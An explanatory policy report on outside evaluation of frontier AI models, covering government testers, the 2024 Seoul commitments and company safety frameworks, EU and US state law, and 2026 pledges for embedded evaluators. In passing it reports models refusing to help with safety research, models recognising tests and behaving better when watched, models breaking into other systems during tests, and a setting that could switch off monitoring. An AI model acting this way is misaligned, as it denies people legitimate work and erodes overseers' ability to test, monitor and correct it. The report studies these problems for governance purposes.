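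In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributed the report to Politico, whose sources said the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. According to Kelly, this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions before the article appeared.

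A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as standing policy for every new frontier model. Meta had made a similar argument in 2024, but now the US government was making it. The argument also fits the Bletchley statement, which gave each government the main role for models developed in its own country.

If the developers share their models only after launch, UK AISI can still query them like anyone else, but it loses the chance to report a problem in time for the developer to fix it before release, and perhaps access to versions without safeguards. The companies would be less responsible for the delay than in 2024, since their own government had asked for it. Still, Sunak's "landmark agreement" turned out to depend on the consent of a second government as well as that of the companies.

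### Strengths and limits of government testers

The best argument for government testing is that assessing weapons risks can require classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, a tester needs to know which details are hard to obtain and which are already in textbooks. A private evaluator may not be allowed to see the information needed to mark the model's answers. Government testers can also bring in specialists from several agencies. They do not depend on the developer for money, which removes one of the main worries about evaluators that companies hire.

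Government testing institutes still depend on developers for access and on politicians for nearly everything else. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, describes the state of the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

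Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because a centre closer to the president might have more power to delay a dangerous model but less freedom to contradict the White House about it.

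The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Some results are too dangerous to publish, but that does not justify publishing nothing. The joint reports of 2024 described the areas tested, the main results and the limits of those results. For most of the centre's 40-odd evaluations, the public has to trust the government much as it would otherwise have to trust the developer.

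Government tests also cover only some of what developers claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the American agreements as focused on hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests in these areas can show that a model can do something harmful, but they provide little evidence of whether it follows the principles in its developer's published constitution or specification, however long the testers have.

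In one published study, UK AISI placed four frontier models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, in the role of coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed attempts. However, the Opus snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety-related research, giving reasons such as the scope of the work or their own involvement in training. A developer that describes its model as a willing partner in safety research would want to know about those refusals, and a test of dangerous capabilities would probably not have revealed them.

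UK AISI later tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and again found no spontaneous sabotage. It also found far fewer refusals than before. But all the models tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved better because they recognised a test.

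## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the published safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea got 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies and the British government still disagreed over testing before release, but each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold.

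The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined just before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported their names on 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its list.

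### What the companies agreed to

The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, companies agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below them, decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one, and keep improving at these tasks. Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise, that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. Paragraph VI covers internal accountability, and the last two cover openness to outsiders.

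The White House commitments mostly listed actions for companies to take, while at Seoul companies agreed to write their own rules and follow them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", so two companies can meet the same commitment with very different thresholds.

The signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that closely follows the 2023 White House commitments and includes external red-teaming. This extended the red-teaming promise to companies that had not signed those commitments in 2023, including xAI and Zhipu.

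As in 2023, a developer slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its models count, because the definition covers only those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". But this is a poor excuse for not publishing a framework, since Magic and G42 published theirs before they had trained frontier models. Magic promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on a coding benchmark.

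### "If at all"

Under Paragraph VIII, companies are to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models, whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and whether the companies follow them.

Paragraph VIII requires developers to explain any outside involvement in their assessments, but it does not require them to involve anyone. A developer could comply fully with one sentence stating that its own staff assess its models, its framework and its compliance, and that no outsider takes part. A developer that let two government institutes test every model but did not mention them in its framework would be in breach.

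Other parts of the text limit this somewhat. A developer with no outside testers would be breaking the promise on external red-teaming, although hiring a few specialists is enough to keep it. Under paragraph I, companies should also consider the results of independent evaluations, though again only "as appropriate". No other paragraph assigns an outsider to check whether a company follows its own rules. Paragraph VII comes closest, since under it companies should share with trusted actors, including their home governments, details they cannot publish.

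The loose wording probably made it easier to get 16 companies from several continents to sign. It also has some use for legislators, who know what to ask for next when they read that nobody checks a company. On the day of the signing, a journalist asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given its own testers' reported lack of access. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

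### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

When the deadline arrived, the Midas Project, a watchdog, gave each of the original 16 signatories a letter grade in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The grades covered the quality of each signatory's written policy and, where there was evidence, how well the signatory had carried it out. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the 16 had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

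The tracker credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific serious risks, including biological weapons, hacking, models acting autonomously and models that deceptively appear to share their developers' aims. But it found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company. Meta and xAI were among the ten that fell short, although Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft. Zhipu had published nothing, so it must have been one of the ten too.

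The tracker advised readers not to take its grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view. This is good advice, because each letter grade reflects both whether a company has published a framework, which anyone can check, and whether the framework is any good, which is much harder to judge. Even the count of ten involves some judgement. The tracker objected, for instance, that Meta had limited part of its security promise to what was commercially practicable, and that Google had made some protections depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a promise with such conditions fulfils the commitment.

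### Who published and who did not

METR's surveys are easier to interpret because they count the policies and compare their contents without grading them. The first, in August 2024, covered three policies. The latest edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), lists twelve companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR is not neutral, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and helps companies write them, but anyone can check its count.

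All twelve are signatories, which leaves eight of the 20 without a framework of the promised kind. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These include all three Chinese signatories. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

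Some of the published frameworks omit things the companies agreed to at Seoul. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. The policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no such conditions, even though paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments includes a promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain.

METR found "accountability" in all twelve companies' policies, but that category includes internal measures, such as naming a responsible officer or letting staff report violations. A policy can therefore qualify without promising outside checks. Under Magic's policy, the company's engineers run the tests, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers".

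### What the frameworks promise about outside evaluation

The table compares what four developers have written about outside evaluation. The wording for the first three comes from METR's December 2025 survey, and xAI's framework took effect on 30 June 2026.

| Developer and framework | Outside evaluation | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (replaced in 2026) | Promised, but only for procedure | "we will commission a third-party review" |
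| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Conditional | "when available and feasible" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Absent from the accountability clause, which covers only disclosure | "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Absent | None |

Anthropic made the firmest promise. It would commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments, and it would choose and pay the reviewer. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's capabilities and shown it to the right people without having to judge whether the report was correct.

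OpenAI's promise of outside testing depends on its own judgement at each step. If it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and outside testing is available and feasible, it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models". It makes a similar promise about outside tests of safeguards, provided that high-quality testing is available. Its internal safety advisory group may also ask for independent expert opinions. If OpenAI concluded that a model needed no deeper testing, it could release the model without any outside evaluation and still comply with its framework.

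Under Google DeepMind's clause, the company aims to inform the authorities, and may consider telling other organisations, if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Officials would learn what the company had found, which is useful in an emergency, but the warning is not a check on whether the finding is right.

Meta's framework is harder to classify. In the testing procedure that METR quotes from it, Meta itself runs an initial set of evaluations on an early checkpoint, then runs further tests if the model shows enough of the relevant capabilities.

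Anthropic's policy has changed the most since the survey. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and four versions since, most recently 3.4.

Among these clauses, only Anthropic's provided for an outsider to check whether the company follows its framework. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, shows why this matters. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework, and treats the release as an evasion of the rules. Settling the dispute requires knowing which safeguards OpenAI had in place and how it interpreted its own text. Under the framework, employees can report suspected violations and OpenAI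 investigates them, but no outside reviewer is assigned to resolve such disputes.

### xAI's late framework

xAI released a draft framework dated 10 February 2025, the day The Midas Project treated as the Seoul deadline. In it, xAI (2025) planned to publish an updated version "within three months". The danger thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology.

The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". This excluded Grok 4, which xAI began training in about September 2024, according to a data disclosure attached to the December 2025 version of its framework (xAI, 2025). The Seoul commitments contain no exemption for models already in training. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), and before finalizing its framework.

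Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, gave the deadline for xAI's final version as 10 May, three months after the date on the draft. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported that xAI had missed it, as The Midas Project had pointed out. Another copy of the draft is dated 20 February, which would move the deadline to 20 May, but xAI missed that too. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, more than three months after the first deadline and six months after the Paris summit.

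The extra time did not produce firmer promises to outsiders. In the draft, xAI said that it "will" have internal and "qualified external red teams" test Grok's safeguards. The corresponding part of the August framework contains no such promise. In a section called "Public transparency and third-party review", xAI (2025) lists four kinds of information that it "may" publish: a review of its own adherence to the framework, benchmark results, measures of how much code its models write, and a survey of its employees. No third party carries out any of these, and the only role for outsiders is that xAI may give unredacted versions to external red teams or government agencies.

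xAI's August framework drops the draft's thresholds for what a model is capable of, which covered six tests of biology and hacking. It does set two numerical limits: Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. These limits measure how Grok behaves, not how dangerous it would be if someone got around its safeguards. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published by AI Lab Watch, considers the loss of the draft's evaluation thresholds the biggest difference between the two versions. This slightly overstates the loss, since the August framework still has the two numerical limits.

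xAI had in fact involved outsiders. It worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio, NIST, the research organisation RAND and others to identify which steps towards biological and chemical weapons its models should not help with. It also cited "independent third-party assessments" of its models' hacking abilities, but did not name the assessors. Anyone wanting to check that claim would not have known whom to ask.

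xAI (2026) removed most of these references from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, shortly before the company became SpaceXAI. It dropped the section on third-party review and no longer mentions outside organisations when describing how it identifies dangerous steps. A month earlier, NIST had announced an agreement for CAISI to test xAI's models, but the framework does not describe this outside check. A sentence about CAISI would have helped satisfy paragraph VIII.

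xAI missed its deadline and received some bad press but no penalty. Since there was no fine, xAI was more likely late because it put other work first than because the work was harder than expected. Much of the August text repeats the draft, so writing it can hardly have taken six months, though internal review may have. The deadline was one of the few terms precise enough for outsiders to prove that xAI had broken a promise. Most of the Seoul commitments are qualified by "as appropriate" or similar wording, so a company can nearly always argue that it complied.

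Legal duties may have affected xAI more than its own deadline did. In the December 2025 version of its safety framework, xAI says it complies with California's frontier AI law, and the June 2026 version takes its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### What publication made possible

At the time of the summit, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". This is the best defence of the frameworks, and he has been partly right. METR can compare Anthropic's "will" with OpenAI's "when available and feasible" because both companies published their policies. Anyone can compare two versions of xAI's framework and see that the company removed its section on third-party review. Without published frameworks, outsiders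 would have had only scattered statements to compare.

The Seoul commitments probably also increased the number of frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks or were close to publishing them, but Naver, G42 and Cohere probably would not have written one in the same period without a summit deadline. This is better evidence of an effect than there is for the White House commitments.

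Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, expected the commitments to prepare the ground for national regulation. California has since required large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. The disclosure requirement is similar to paragraph VIII of the commitments.

Comparison has limits when companies write the standards themselves, as The Midas Project complains. Companies can also change those standards, since the Seoul text allows approaches to "evolve" as long as companies publish their reasons. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. An outside reviewer who finds that a company has followed its framework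 therefore also needs to say which version it followed and what the company removed from the previous one.

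## European and state law on outside evaluation

Developers that accept the European Union's rule on outside evaluation must bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model in Europe, unless one of two exceptions applies. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring audits, but the laws they passed in 2025 rely mainly on disclosure.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

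The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, then assess and reduce the risks.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify how developers must meet its requirements. The details are in a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The rule on outside evaluators is in its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following the Code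 does not conclusively prove compliance, however.

It is debatable whether the Act itself requires outside evaluators. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, thinks involving them is a key element of the duty to assess and mitigate risks. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* bases this view on Article 55(1)(b). But that clause does not mention outside evaluators, so a company that had not signed the Code could contest the AI Office's reading in court.

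The first draft of the Code named the AI Office as a possible tester of models before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. In the final version, developers appoint the evaluators.

### What evaluators must get

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the EU market. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The developer's own staff evaluate the model for each risk, and under Appendix 3.5, qualified outside evaluators must do so too. The outside evaluators need expertise in that risk, experience testing models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect any trade secrets they see.

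The chapter sets the same standard of access for outsiders as for the developer's own evaluation teams. "As appropriate", this includes:

- the model's internal activations, output probabilities and chain of thought
- the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough computing power and engineering support to run the tests properly

Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which protects unpublished questions.

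The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. About two months after Anthropic signed the Code, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example and not a minimum.

Under the rule, a company could use a model internally for months before any outside evaluator had to examine it. Developers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, but these do not have to meet the standards for full evaluations or involve outsiders.

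The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office. The chapter has no rule on who pays the evaluator. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and wants evaluators to be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Applying the financial criterion strictly could disqualify evaluators that depend on one developer's fees.

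Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality obligations. The developer attaches any available outside reports to its Model Report, a confidential safety report for the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing and disclosure, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit is much firmer than anything in the White House or Seoul commitments.

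### When a developer needs no outside evaluator

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this as a model "already proven comparably safe", which is too generous because nobody outside the company has to confirm the comparison before release.

Suppose a developer released Model A in March, after a full assessment with outside evaluators. In September it wants to release Model B, which it has trained further on programming, and argues that it can skip outside evaluation because the two models are similar enough.

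The developer first has to show that Model A can serve as a "safe reference model". Model A has been through the full assessment, the AI Office has its report, and the developer knows the model well, so Model A qualifies unless there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the models separately for each risk. It must foresee no materially different way for Model B to cause harm. Model B must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and there must be no known difference between the models likely to increase the risk materially. Take these invented scores, where a higher number means a more dangerous model:

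| Risk | Model A | Model B | Outside evaluator needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | 61% | 60% | Probably not |
| Cyberattacks | 48% | 57% | Yes, unless the increase is "minor" |
| Loss of control | 22% | 21% | Depends on other differences |

The developer has a good case on weapons. On cyberattacks, it could argue that the extra nine points came from easy exercises and so count as a minor increase, because the chapter allows it to disregard "minor increases" that do not materially raise the risk. The chapter sets no numerical threshold for "minor". But this argument should fail, because the extra programming training is itself a known difference that could well make Model B better at hacking.

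Loss of control is harder to assess. Model B scores slightly lower, but perhaps only because it recognises tests more often than Model A and, like Claude Fable 5.2, behaves better when it does. A developer that knew of this difference could hardly claim the exception in good faith. One that had never checked for it would have a stronger claim, because the condition covers only "known" differences. The required safety margin for measurement errors reduces this problem but does not remove it.

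The developer must justify its conclusions in the Model Report, which is normally due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must describe whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release, but it need not fully justify having none. The AI Office might therefore not see that justification until three weeks after release.

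Model B could later serve as the reference for Model C. The chapter doesn't require outsiders to have evaluated a reference model, so a developer could release several models in a row, each only slightly more capable than the last, without any outside evaluation. Models already on the market when the Code appeared can also serve as references, even if they never went through the full assessment. Allowing these older models matters little at the frontier, where new models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, but it could exempt many smaller models.

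The second exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still fails to appoint one, it can release the model but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

When the Code came out, developers could realistically have struggled to find qualified outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote in August that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Stricter independence requirements could worsen the shortage, and a developer could then claim that nobody qualified was available. The AI Office will have to weigh this risk when it finishes its scoring system.

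### Who signed, and why Meta refused

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it had announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). That chapter contains the rule on outside evaluators, so xAI has promised more under the Code than in its own safety framework, which no longer mentions outside review. The Commission's list of signatories does not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Zhipu.

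Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also argued that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

The complaint about scope is most plausible for the Code's rule on outside evaluators, because Article 55 does not mention them, although Kaplan did not single out that rule. The complaint about uncertainty is a weaker reason not to sign. Words like "adequate" and "minor" are vague, but a company that rejects the Code still has to work out what Article 55 requires, with less guidance.

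The European Commission replied that refusing to sign the Code does not release a company from the Act. Its *General FAQ* says that developers that do not adhere to the Code "need to demonstrate compliance through other means". Meta could in principle argue that its internal testing is enough, but it would have to persuade an AI Office that considers outside evaluators a key part of the duty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

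### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office gained its powers over frontier developers on schedule, although the EU postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

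The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. Some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine. Fines for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models can reach 3% of annual turnover.

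The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the AI Office's reach. That would seriously hinder investigations of accidents inside a laboratory. It should matter less for the rule on outside evaluators, because a developer must complete those evaluations to put a model on the market, a step the Act clearly covers.

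Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if documents are not enough. This could give Europe the kind of government check that Britain has had to negotiate for. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers.

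Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* that access alone is insufficient, because nobody compels developers to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and give the AI Office this information on request. Lena's claim is a fairer description of what the public can see.

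By late November, the Commission was still gathering information and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the source for this account, also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, which complained that the most demanding duties still rested on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including claims about test results.

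### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much third-party evaluators were involved.

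A developer that involved no outside evaluators can comply with California's law by saying so. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that invented an outside assessment could be fined. Because the summaries are public, ordinary readers may learn more about who tested a model under California's law than under the EU's rules, which keep reports confidential, even though California requires less testing.

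California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual independent audits from 2026. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act lost its audit clause in much the same way. As introduced in 2025, the bill required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance and to publish a redacted copy of the report. Legislators removed these requirements before passing the bill that June. They kept a duty to record tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, which would have helped an auditor.

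Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them every year. That office could become another kind of outside check, though much will depend on its staff and on what developers have to show them.

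### Lobbying over outside checks

Companies have mostly lobbied against whole bills, so it is hard to establish who got an audit clause removed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for substantial changes, then concluded that the benefits of the amended bill, which still required audits, probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after the audit clause had been removed from that bill.

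In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Accepting the Code would have tied California to a stricter rule on outside evaluation than the one in SB 53. Accepting a federal agreement could have replaced the state's public disclosures with results the public might never see.

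In New York, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly. The campaign began months after the audit clause was removed, so it could not have caused the removal, but it may have discouraged legislators from restoring the clause.

The clearest objection to outside evaluation itself came from CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. While experts were drafting the Code, it complained that external risk assessments were burdensome. The drafters kept the requirement, and Google still signed the Code.

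U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would impose penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November, proposing a law that would require outside testing.

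## The September 2026 pledges and the White House Accord

No law in Europe or the United States requires an AI developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In mid-September 2026, the heads of five developers publicly supported giving evaluators this access. By the end of the month, six companies had signed an accord with President Trump under which each would have an external auditor. Only four companies were involved in both, and an auditor under the accord may see much less than an evaluator working inside the company.

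### What the five heads of companies supported

Dario Amodei of Anthropic started the discussion by calling on the leading developers to slow down. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that companies were reporting more and more cases of AI agents going rogue. On 12 September, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had backed Amodei's call.

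*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government so that developers could coordinate, since competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Companies don't need a waiver to admit evaluators, because each can do so on its own.

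The AI Evaluator Forum says five people have called for outside organisations to work inside frontier companies: Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Charnock and colleagues published at GovAI on 21 September, makes the stronger claim that chief executives had "committed to hosting" such assessments. That claim fits Anthropic and OpenAI, which both began to carry out their pledges that autumn. Whether it fits the other three is less clear, because someone can call for evaluators across the industry without promising to admit one.

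Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Musk also suggested American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which some people thought unlikely given how fiercely the developers compete. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

### What evaluators asked for in reply

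The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Several signatories run or work for evaluators such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and would gain work and influence if developers accepted the letter's terms.

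The letter's first condition is independence. A frontier company may not own or govern the evaluator, the two may have no other significant business together, and no payment may depend on the findings. A developer may still pay for the evaluation, but the rule would exclude firms that earn large fees from that developer for other work, which could include some of the big audit and consulting firms.

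The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff as the company's own senior risk assessors. They make an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety. But the company could call almost any detail of its monitoring a matter of security, and the letter does not specify who would settle such a dispute.

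The other conditions cover disagreements between evaluators and the company, or among the evaluators themselves. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak to the board directly, and they need protection against lawsuits and loss of funding after an unwelcome finding. Protecting their funding is the hardest of these to arrange, because a contract can forbid a developer to sue but can hardly oblige it to hire the same evaluator again.

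The letter cites AEF-1, a set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of such conditions in a formal standard. It notes early use by three evaluators: Transluce for an evaluation on mental health, METR for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and SecureBio in its published principles. The signatories acknowledge that embedded evaluators will need far more than this to be effective.

Charnock and colleagues deal more with how an assessment would run. They identify seven questions for anyone designing one:

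- **Scope**: which risks and systems the assessment covers
- **Information gathering**: how the evaluator obtains evidence
- **Duration**: how long the evaluator stays
- **Timing**: when the work takes place
- **Terms of engagement**: what the evaluator and the company agree on before starting
- **Disclosure**: what the evaluator may tell the public
- **Escalation**: whom the evaluator alerts to a serious problem

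They recommend that developers start with the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models. Assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The flaw a METR researcher found at Anthropic, where changing one setting could switch off monitoring, shows why evaluators need to work continuously and have someone to alert. An evaluator who reports once a year might find such a flaw only months after someone introduced it, and an evaluator with nobody to alert would have to wait for the next report to raise it.

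Charnock and colleagues also argue that working inside the company allows deeper access under stronger security controls, which partly answers developers' worry about leaks.

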